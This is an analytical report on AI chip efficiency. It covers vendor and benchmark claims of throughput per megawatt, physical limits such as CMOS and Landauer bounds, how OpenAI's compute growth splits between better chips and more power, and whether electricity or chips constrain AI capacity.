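NVIDIA's more recent claims use benchmarks based on coding agents. SemiAnalysis's AgentX replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Most of an agent's input repeats earlier steps, so the rack can reuse its KV cache if it has enough memory to store it. AgentX divides output by the power an operator must provision.

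*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at a fixed standard of service. In the fastest tier for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 75% of requests must reach 180 tokens per second, and 95% must start producing output within 3 seconds. The benchmark counts only the measured power of the GPUs and their memory, not that of host processors, networks or cooling, so its per-megawatt figures are not directly comparable with AgentX's.

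| Claimed gain per megawatt | Comparison | Model and test | Speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50× | GB300 and Hopper | Not specified (InferenceX) | "Low latency" |
| Up to 40× | GB300 and H200 | DeepSeek R1, 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | Not specified |
| Up to 15× | GB300 and H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | Not specified |
| About 80× | GB300 and H200 | Kimi K3, AgentX | "Comparable" |
| Up to 20× (agents) | GB300 and H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AA-AgentPerf | 180 tokens/s |
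| Up to 30× | Vera Rubin and GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | 160 tokens/s |

NVIDIA announced the 50× figure without naming the model, the number format or the exact speed. The baseline was probably the H100, because *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), SemiAnalysis's February 2026 release of GB300 results, used that Hopper chip. Hopper GPUs have no FP4 arithmetic, so if the GB300 ran in FP4, part of the gain came from the shorter format.

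The gain over the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory, varies widely with the model. On the same AgentX benchmark, NVIDIA reports up to 15× for DeepSeek V4 Pro and roughly 80× for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Quilici and colleagues note that Hopper performs poorly on Kimi K3 partly because of the model's size and partly because developers had not tuned their software to run it on the older chips. Further tuning for Hopper could therefore narrow the 80× gap.

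In AA-AgentPerf, NVIDIA supplied the GB300 configuration. Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration and cautions that it may have more room for improvement.

*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that a Vera Rubin rack did up to 30 times more work per watt than a GB300 rack in NVIDIA's own test. NVIDIA's technical post gives the speed as 160 tokens per second per user. Koparkar lists NVFP4 among the Vera Rubin rack's features but does not say which number format the test used. A Hot Chips conference slide, described by ServeTheHome, shows the gain rising from 10× to as much as 30× as the speed increases, so the 30× figure applies at high speeds.

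The workload also favours Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues had expected Rubin's advantage to grow with long contexts and larger models, which need more memory bandwidth than DeepSeek R1 does with short requests. Response speed is therefore not the only reason for the gap between their 2–4× and NVIDIA's 30×.

NVIDIA's claim of a millionfold gain over six generations implies an average of tenfold per generation. Dally estimated that efficiency rose 1,250-fold from the K20X to the B200, so chips account for only a small part of such a gain. There is also no obvious way to test six generations on equal terms. The GB300 serves Kimi K3 at up to about 215 tokens per second per user, well beyond what the H200 can reach, and much older GPUs would do far worse. A comparison over that span would almost certainly have to change the model or format, or use a speed that the oldest chips could barely reach.

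### From output to revenue

A provider can avoid running GB300 racks at speeds where they produce very little. SemiAnalysis took this into account in the Rubin results it published in September 2026. It estimated that a Vera Rubin rack would bring in 39% more annual revenue and 42% more profit per gigawatt than the strongest GB300 configuration, according to Asianet Newsable.

The same press report says that Rubin can earn more than twice Blackwell's profit per gigawatt on "key agentic workloads". Both figures could be right if the larger one covers only selected workloads or compares Rubin with a weaker Blackwell configuration. The 42% figure is the better guide to the value of an upgrade because it compares Rubin with the best available use of the older rack.

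SemiAnalysis also found that Rubin had up to 67 times the GB300's throughput per dollar of total cost at 170 tokens per second, a speed close to the GB300's limit. The same benchmark showed a 39% increase in revenue when the GB300 ran at the speed where it earns the most.

Neither number measures efficiency for every user. Some customers will pay much more for fast answers, and Rubin offers them a service that the GB300 can hardly provide. When nobody is waiting for the output, as when generating large amounts of training data, an operator can use big batches, and the roughly twofold gain at the slow end of Ibarra and colleagues' curve is more relevant. Some reinforcement-learning experiments, however, also depend on generation speed.

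### Gains on unchanged chips

Better software can raise a rack's output on the same hardware. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. Each correct prediction saves one read of the main model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples decoding output at a fixed batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

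Ibarra and colleagues compare Rubin with the GB200 running 2025 software and the GB200 running July 2026 software, which gives a rough measure of progress in software. At 200 tokens per second, Rubin's cost per token was about five times lower than the GB200's with the 2025 software but only three times lower with the newer software, so the GB200 had become about 1.7 times as productive at that speed. At 150 tokens per second, the same calculation gives a software gain of between 2.7 and 5.3 times.

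NVIDIA reports that improvements to its TensorRT-LLM software raised the GB200's performance on low-latency work by up to five times in four months. SemiAnalysis recorded a 100-fold improvement for DeepSeek V4 in 26 days. The measurements began on the day of the model's release, when developers had had little time to adapt their software, so much of the increase was probably due to a low starting point. In August 2026, AMD's MI355X matched NVIDIA's B200 in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro until an update to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, put the B200 ahead. The ranking changed within a week, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

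Koparkar writes that NVIDIA's software for managing power across a site lets operators install up to 40% more GPUs on the same supply. This raises output per provisioned megawatt even if each GPU uses as much energy per token as before.

Hardware gains can also exceed what the specifications suggest. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but the model weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all the extra memory can hold KV caches. In Quilici and colleagues' test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of context and a B200 server for 22 million. The B300 server read 91% of the context it needed from fast memory while serving 384 sessions at once, compared with 73% for the B200 server with 196 sessions, so the B200 relied more on slower memory.

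SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times as much output from a GB300 rack as from a GB200 rack on DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two have the same memory bandwidth. It attributes part of the gain to the GB300's 50% larger memory capacity.

Software may still widen Rubin's lead. Programmers had to rewrite their low-level code when they moved from Hopper to Blackwell, which left a lot of room for improvement. Rubin can run Blackwell's code from the start, but Ibarra and colleagues expect gains once engineers tune it for the new chip.

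### Growth in capacity for AI agents

These differences affect how fast the world's supply of AI computing is growing. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 had 4.6 times the capacity to run AI agents, and 2.6 times the 8-bit computing capacity, of those sold up to the same quarter of 2025.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The index accounts for arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, communication between chips, and support for shorter number formats. Epoch AI combined the index with its estimates of chip sales to calculate the growth in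 agent capacity. Uncertainty about those sales gives a 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x for that growth.

Blackwell chips, including Blackwell Ultra, supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only 50% of peak computing capacity. Google's Ironwood (TPU v7) supplied about 14% of agent capacity.

Neither growth rate is a measure of efficiency, since much of the increase came from installing more chips and using more power. But both describe the same chips, so their ratio does not depend on how much power those chips draw:

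4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.8

Agent capacity per megawatt therefore grew about 1.8 times as much as 8-bit compute per megawatt. The usual peak-speed figures understated the year's improvement for this type of work.

The index estimates what the hardware could do and doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300's actual output was about half the estimate. If other chips fall short by a similar proportion, the estimated growth rate is still roughly right, but it is too high if newer chips fall short by more.

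Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. The gain from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large. By Epoch AI's index, a GB300 GPU has eight times the capacity of an H200, while a Vera Rubin GPU will have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

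## A study of physical limits: how much further silicon chips can improve

Almost all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) circuits, which represent bits by charging and discharging transistors and the wires between them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the physical limit on how efficient these circuits can become. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule in a 4-bit format. Converted to 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100.

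### Energy for switching and for wires

Ho and colleagues add up two costs for each operation, switching transistors and charging wires:

**energy = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²**

*Q* is the heat lost each time a transistor switches, and *N* is the number of transistors that switch. The paper assumes that each switch also charges one wire of length *L*, with capacitance *C* per metre, to the supply voltage *V*.

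| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (*Q*) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation (*N*) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre (*C*) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Wire length (*L*) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage (*V*) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range for *Q* comes from the energy a transistor needs to hold a bit reliably despite heat. The range for *N* is based on a bare 4-bit multiplier, which takes about 300 transistors. The lower figure of 30 assumes that only about 10% of them switch at a time, as in practical chips. The upper figure allows ten times as many transistors for control circuits and assumes that they all switch.

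In the worst case, capacitance stays at today's value, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Wires are about five times as long as the spacing between transistor gates. An industry roadmap projects that this spacing will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. In the best case, the spacing shrinks to 2.5 nanometres, near the smallest size that seems physically possible.

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching uses 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges. Their geometric mean, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, is about half as high because whenever one of the two energies is large, it dominates the sum. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, or roughly 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

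### How many years remain

A multiplier's work grows with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues divide the 4-bit ceiling by 16 to get a 16-bit ceiling of 294 TFLOP per joule. The H100 achieves 1.41 TFLOP per joule. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency can still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

Newer chips change the starting point. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU at 4,000 TFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic and 35,000 in dense FP4. Before the launch, SemiAnalysis gave the dense FP4 figure as 50,000, but NVIDIA lists that number as the sparse figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an unofficial report that NVIDIA raised the chip's rated power from 1,800 to 2,300 watts.

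The time left before a chip reaches the ceiling is

**years = ln(ceiling ÷ current efficiency) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)**

For the B200 at 1.3× a year, this is ln(131) ÷ ln(1.3) = 18.6 years. The next table counts from the end of 2026.

| Starting point | TFLOP/J | Room to ceiling | Years at 1.3× | Years at 1.4× | Years at 1.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin at 2,300 W, 16-bit | 1.7 | 169× | 19.6 | 15.2 | 9.7 |
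| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 | 131× | 18.6 | 14.5 | 9.2 |
| Ironwood at about 600 W, 16-bit | 3.8 | 77× | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W, FP4 | 15.2 | 309× | 21.9 | 17.0 | 10.8 |

At 1.3× a year, the date is 2043 or 2048, depending on the starting figure. Rubin may also be more efficient than its rated power suggests. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of these GPUs into a 100-megawatt site, which leaves 2,500 watts for each GPU and its overheads, so the chips there probably draw well under 2,300 watts.

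Uncertainty about the ceiling matters more, since raising or lowering it fivefold shifts the date by about six years at 1.3× annual growth and three years at 1.7×. The growth rate has the largest effect. Of the three rates, 1.7× is the least realistic because it comes from a trend that counts the switch to shorter number formats as growth, whereas the ceiling here is for a fixed format. The recent 16-bit rate was about 1.3×. At that rate, improvement from the B200 would reach the ceiling around 2045, or around 2039 if the ceiling is one standard deviation lower and 2051 if it is one higher.

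### Landauer's limit

Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies to one way of building chips. A more general limit, which Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, applies to any device that erases information. Erasing a bit forces two possible states into one, and thermodynamics requires the device to give off at least this much heat:

**energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum energy per erasure is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives the equivalent maximum of 3.48 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule.

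Comparing this with chips requires knowing how many bits an operation erases. An 8-bit multiplication takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. This is about 25,000 times Ho and colleagues' ceiling at the same precision.

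Reliability explains part of the gap. The chance that heat flips a bit is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy barrier protecting it. A barrier of only *kT* ln 2 would fail half the time. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 *kT*. Its simulations of the newest type of transistor give 30 to 50 attojoules per switch (an attojoule, or aJ, is 10⁻¹⁸ joules).

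A multiplication also needs thousands of switches, plus wiring. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) lists 210 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for a BF16 multiplication and 110 fJ for an addition.

| Step | Energy | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit at 300 K | 0.0029 aJ | 1 |
| Switch reliably (100 *kT*) | 0.4 aJ | 140 |
| Switch one modern transistor | 30–50 aJ | 10,000–17,000 |
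| Multiply and add in BF16, circuits only | 320 fJ | 110 million |
| Multiply and add on a B200, at rated power | 890 fJ | 310 million |

Running a device faster takes more energy per operation, because it reaches Landauer's limit only if it works infinitely slowly. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes one bit of memory that came close to the limit. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports that flipping the bit at −269 °C takes about five times the limit for that temperature. That limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator would use about 70 times as much energy as the heat it removed. Together, the bit and its refrigerator would still need at least five times the room-temperature limit.

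### What could move the ceiling

The estimate already accounts for lower voltage. Current chips run at roughly 0.7 volts, and since wire energy depends on the voltage squared, a drop to 0.2 volts would cut it about 12-fold. The studies that Ho and colleagues cite disagree about how low the voltage can go in a useful chip. One found that a 16 × 16 multiplier uses the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages the circuit runs more slowly and leaks current for longer. Another put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, which would only halve wire energy. The low-voltage test chip that Dally described reached about 2% of the 4-bit ceiling.

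Stacked memory is in mass production, and each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of it. It brings real chips closer to the limit Ho and colleagues calculated but doesn't raise that limit, because they counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and left out moving data to and from external memory. Stacking memory directly on top of the processor would further shorten the distance data travels. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) lists such three-dimensional packaging among emerging methods.

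Optical links have reached commercial network equipment. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* reports that NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 switch, its first with optical components built into the chip package, is five times as power-efficient as earlier models. Even cutting Epoch AI's 14% overhead for switches and management machines to a fifth would save only about 10% of a site's power. The wires in Ho and colleagues' model are much shorter than the wavelength of light, so light cannot replace them.

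Analogue computing could reduce energy use further by avoiding most of the switching. In a design with two transistors and a capacitor per cell, the cell stores a weight as electric charge and multiplies by letting current flow, so a few movements of charge replace thousands of switching events. The multiplication happens where the weights are stored, so the chip also avoids fetching them. Mamaluy and colleagues put the design at 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, but this figure covers only single devices, and they say the design needs transistors optimised for different properties.

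Liang describes in-memory computing as a research effort rather than a feature of mainstream accelerators. A related approach, thermodynamic computing, uses random physical fluctuations in the calculation. The British research agency ARIA presented one such chip, Normal Computing's CN101, in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026).

Reversible computing is the only one of these methods that could in principle beat Landauer's limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it does not have to erase bits. It also changes its voltages gradually and recovers much of the energy that would otherwise become heat. The London company Vaire Computing tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the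 same calculation. The chip used simple shift registers and adders made with a 22-nanometre process, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*.

Vaire's roadmap includes an AI inference chip in 2027 and a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency in 10 to 15 years, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025). t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company still needed more demonstration chips.

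Cost is a serious obstacle, because reversible chips save energy by running slowly. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so twice as many chips can do the same work on half the power. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, an operator would spend another $30,000 on hardware to save $1,500 of electricity. This makes sense only where power is very scarce or if chips become much cheaper.

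### Will gains slow before the ceiling?

Some researchers expect chips to stop improving much sooner. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the practical minimum for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules per operation, or 10 TFLOP per joule. That limit cannot hold for every number format, since Rubin's FP4 rating already exceeds 10 TFLOP per joule. At 16 bits, however, it would allow chips to become only 4.4 times as efficient as the B200, a level they would reach in under six years if efficiency grew 1.3× a year.

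Leakage could also lower the ceiling. Ho and colleagues found it negligible in modern transistors if the supply voltage stays high enough, but their estimate also relies on voltages as low as 0.1 volts. Keeping the voltage at 0.6 volts, with everything else at mid-range, makes the ceiling about 3.6 times lower. If efficiency improves by 1.3× a year, chips would then reach the ceiling five years sooner.

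The cited roadmap values are more discouraging. If gate spacing falls to 38 nanometres and voltage falls from 0.7 to 0.6 volts by 2037, the energy needed to charge each wire will fall only about 1.7-fold. Past progress was also uneven. *Exstill* (2026) reports that between the 45- and 7-nanometre processes, energy use fell 2.1- to 4.3-fold for arithmetic, 1.3- to 2.4-fold for on-chip memory, and less than twofold per unit length of wire.

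Memory is the strongest reason to expect an early slowdown. At the ceiling, a 4-bit operation would take 0.21 femtojoules. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* gives figures that put the energy to fetch a 4-bit number from an older generation of stacked memory at about 22,000 femtojoules. The chip would have to use each number about 100,000 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the fetch. Even with a small on-chip memory, it would have to use each number more than 2,000 times. Unless moving data took far less energy, real workloads could not get near the ceiling, however good the transistors became.

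Heat density is a weaker argument because it mainly limits a chip's speed rather than how much it can do per joule. It does increase leakage, though, and makes it harder to stack memory on top of a processor.

Those who expect the trend to continue cite gains from chip redesign. Liang finds that between 2012 and 2025, efficiency per GPU rose about 100-fold at 16 bits and up to 1,000-fold with FP4, even though each new manufacturing process brought a smaller gain. These increases average 1.43× and 1.70× a year, but both include the one-time gain from Tensor Cores.

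Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need. If energy use fell in proportion to the number of transistors, removing all the extra ones might sustain growth in compute per watt of 1.3× a year for about nine years. The real gain would be smaller, because a programmable chip needs some of those extra transistors.

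The US Department of Energy aims to make microelectronics 100 times more efficient within a decade and 1,000 times more efficient within two, according to Mamaluy and colleagues. Meeting the ten-year target would require efficiency to improve 1.58× a year, faster than the recent trend for 16-bit computation. A 1,000-fold gain on today's AI chips would exceed Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling, so it would probably require analogue, reversible or other unconventional hardware.

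## OpenAI's computing fleet: how much growth came from better chips and how much from more power

A company's computing power depends on how much electricity its chips use and how much arithmetic they do with it. OpenAI is the best case for separating the two because it is the only leading AI developer that has published its computing capacity over time in units of power. Its chief financial officer reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). OpenAI rents nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies.

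### Splitting the growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the size of the same fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s that would have the same peak speed. Dividing these estimates by OpenAI's power figures gives H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

| End of year | Power (GW) | Fleet (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515,000 |
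| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917,000 |
| Growth over two years | 9.5× | 16.9× | 1.78× |

The two kinds of growth multiply together (9.5 × 1.78 = 16.9), so a logarithmic scale gives each its share:

**share from better chips = ln 1.78 ÷ ln 16.9 = 20%**

Better chips account for 20% of the growth in OpenAI's computing fleet, and extra power accounts for the other 80%. The chips' share rose from 17% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, when NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs became most of the fleet.

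The fifth of the growth that came from better chips had a large effect on the final fleet. With chips no more efficient than those in its 2023 fleet, OpenAI's 1.9 GW would have supported about 979,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1.74 million, and reaching 1.74 million would have taken 3.4 GW. With the better chips but only the original 0.2 GW, OpenAI would have had about 183,000.

### How reliable is the split?

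Epoch AI estimated the fleet's computing capacity partly from the power figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that the conversion uses the specifications of NVIDIA's main GPUs and servers, plus assumptions about which chips OpenAI had each year. Dividing the estimated capacity by power therefore largely recovers the efficiency that Epoch AI assumed. The 1.78-fold gain equals 1.33× a year, almost the same as the trend for AI supercomputers, but this only weakly confirms the estimate because both figures rely on similar specifications.

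The assumed efficiency is plausible, though a little high for 2025. If a site uses 2.44 watts for each watt of GPU power, as in the earlier examples, a gigawatt supports about 585,000 H100s, or enough B200s to equal 930,000 H100s. The 2023 figure is somewhat below the H100 number, as expected, because the fleet still included older A100s. The 2025 figure nearly matches the B200 number even though OpenAI still had many older chips, so Epoch AI probably assumed lower overheads.

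OpenAI's spending provides a partly independent check on the size of its fleet. Media reports put its 2025 cloud computing bill at $16 billion, and Epoch AI found that dividing this by plausible rental prices gives a fleet of broadly similar size. If the fleet grew at a steady rate during the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of about $2 each per hour. This supports the total for 2025 but provides little evidence about how efficiency changed.

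Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 2025 fleet is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. With the other figures unchanged, better chips would account for 10% of the growth at the low end and 26% at the high end. Rounding in OpenAI's 2023 figure matters less, since the chips' share stays between about 18% and 22% for any value from 0.15 to 0.25 GW if computing power per gigawatt is the same.

Epoch AI's database of worldwide chip sales allows a similar calculation without OpenAI's disclosures. Its entries for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents with a combined rated power of 1.4 GW, or 3.6 GW after multiplying by 2.5 for overheads. By the end of 2025, the total was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 30 GW.

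| Growth from end of 2023 to end of 2025 | OpenAI | All AI chips sold since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 9.5× | 8.4× |
| Computing power per GW | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| Total computing power | 17× | 13× |
| Share from better chips | 20% | 16% |

The early sales data leave out some manufacturers and all chips sold before 2022. Including the older, less efficient chips would probably raise the 16% somewhat. The calculation also uses rated power, a weakness it shares with the OpenAI estimate.

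Both columns measure peak arithmetic, which understates Blackwell's capacity to run AI agents. Better chips therefore probably contributed more than a fifth of the growth in OpenAI's capacity to run agents.

### What efficiency is worth

How much a company gains from efficient chips depends on whether it is short of power or chips. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford University's Hazy Research group, models a country's AI capacity as the smaller of what its power supply can support and what its chips can support. Any GPUs or electricity beyond that limit go unused.

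Money can also be the limit. The next table shows what a company gains from a chip that matches its current one in price and speed but uses half the electricity.

| Scarce input | Extra computing power |
|---|---|
| Power | 100% |
| Money | 5–8% |
| Chips | None |

If each chip uses half as much power, a company short of power can run twice as many chips. The middle row, for a company short of money, uses an estimate by the Dutch bank Rabobank that power makes up 10–15% of a data centre's total cost. Halving the electricity bill reduces the total by 5–7.5%, so the same budget buys 5–8% more computing. The gain would be somewhat larger because the site would also need less cooling and electrical equipment. A company that cannot get more chips saves electricity but gets no more computing.

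More efficient chips can also shift the limit from power to chip supply. Suppose a company can get 100,000 H100s, but its 100-megawatt site can support only 58,500. If each chip used half as much power, the site could support 117,000, but the company would have only 100,000. Its computing capacity would therefore rise 1.7-fold rather than double.

New chips are usually both faster and more efficient. A company short of chips still benefits from a new generation, but from the extra speed per chip rather than the efficiency.

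### Does power limit AI computing?

NVIDIA treats a site's power supply as a hard limit. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, the company presented Rubin in terms of how much computing fits into 100 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026). NVIDIA also argued that operators waste capacity by reserving enough power for every rack's worst-case peak. Google also promotes its TPUs on performance per watt. Both companies have a commercial interest in this measure because it favours their newest chips.

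Others outside the chip industry also see power as the main limit. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Ma reports in a newsletter that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was short of power rather than GPUs, and that GPUs would sit idle without powered buildings.

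Epoch AI researchers took the opposite view in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, whose subtitle calls power less of a bottleneck than people think. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a later Epoch AI overview, gives the main economic reason: energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

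The case for a power shortage rests mainly on delays in connecting data centres to the grid. Rabobank reports that connecting a US site takes 36 to 84 months, while building the data centre takes 12 to 24. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the country has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it to the sites. One such site is Stargate in Abilene, Texas, a joint venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank that should draw 1.2 GW at peak. Developers often have to pay large deposits or promise to pay for power whether or not they use it, and SemiAnalysis notes that in many cases the utility faces no penalty for late delivery.

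Developers can avoid the wait by generating their own electricity on site, usually from natural gas. Rabobank puts the cost at $100–165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90–95 from the grid. If power at grid prices is 10–15% of a data centre's total cost, on-site power raises that total by 0.5% to 12.5%.

This premium is small compared with the revenue lost by waiting. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so the largest price difference, $75 per megawatt-hour, adds about $660 million a year. Friar's figures show that OpenAI had at least $10 billion in annualised revenue for each gigawatt of capacity. This is revenue rather than profit, and an additional gigawatt might earn less than the average one, but a company with chips ready to install still has a strong reason to pay the premium.

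Many companies are turning to on-site power. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), Microsoft had signed contracts for more than 5 GW of on-site capacity since the start of the year. Google, long reluctant to use on-site gas, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming.

On-site power can also be slow to install, and it may worsen local air pollution. Fuel cells can be ready in 90 days, but Rabobank says heavy-duty gas turbines take three to seven years. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing turbines quickly. Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, then rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis.

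Grid operators build enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand, so much of it is idle at other times. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* estimates that 76 to 126 GW could be available to users willing to pause for a few hours during peaks. Ostrovsky gives 76 GW for data centres that cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours of full operation. They would lose little computing, but using this capacity would first require solving significant technical problems.

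The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. This shows that working GPUs were scarce, but a shortage of either chips or powered buildings could explain it, because a rental includes both. Installation times are better evidence of which was scarce. In May 2025 CoreWeave said it took about three months to get delivered hardware into paid use, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. If a growing shortage of powered buildings had been its main problem, installation should have taken longer. However, CoreWeave is only one company, and its experience does not rule out the idle GPUs that Nadella described.

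Leading AI chips need stacked memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to join it to the processor. A shortage of either reduces the number of finished chips, and more power would not make up for it.

Epoch AI expects industry spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. This spending already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once that is no longer possible, quadrupling their computing power every year would require total spending to more than double annually.

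Power is therefore the clearest limit at an existing site, where the owner may wait years for a larger connection. It has not stopped OpenAI from growing, as the company roughly tripled its power in 2024 and again in 2025. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, says it is unclear which constraint will decide how many planned data centres actually use power. The candidates include chips, sites, grid connections and economics. If finance becomes the main constraint, efficiency will be worth much less than it is to a company that has money to spend but no spare power at its site.

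### Huawei's clusters: more chips and more power

Chinese companies, by contrast, are short of advanced chips rather than power. American export controls restrict their access to these chips and the machines that make them. Patel, Nishball and Xie (*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, 2025) note that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. Huawei has responded to the chip shortage by connecting large numbers of weaker chips into clusters. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, told Yicai Global that only such clusters could overcome the limits of China's chip manufacturing (*Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*, 2026).

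The CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, four of which contain only network switches. Each chip is about a third as fast as an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, but the system has more than five times as many chips as NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 rack. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, lists the system's power as 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 kilowatts for the GB200 rack.

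Huawei's 2026 successor, the Atlas 950, uses cabinets of 64 Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei lists each cabinet's power as about 100 kilowatts. All speeds in the next table are peak rates.

| System | Chips | BF16 speed (PFLOP/s) | Power (kW) | TFLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 | 145 | 1.24 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 | 559 | 0.54 |
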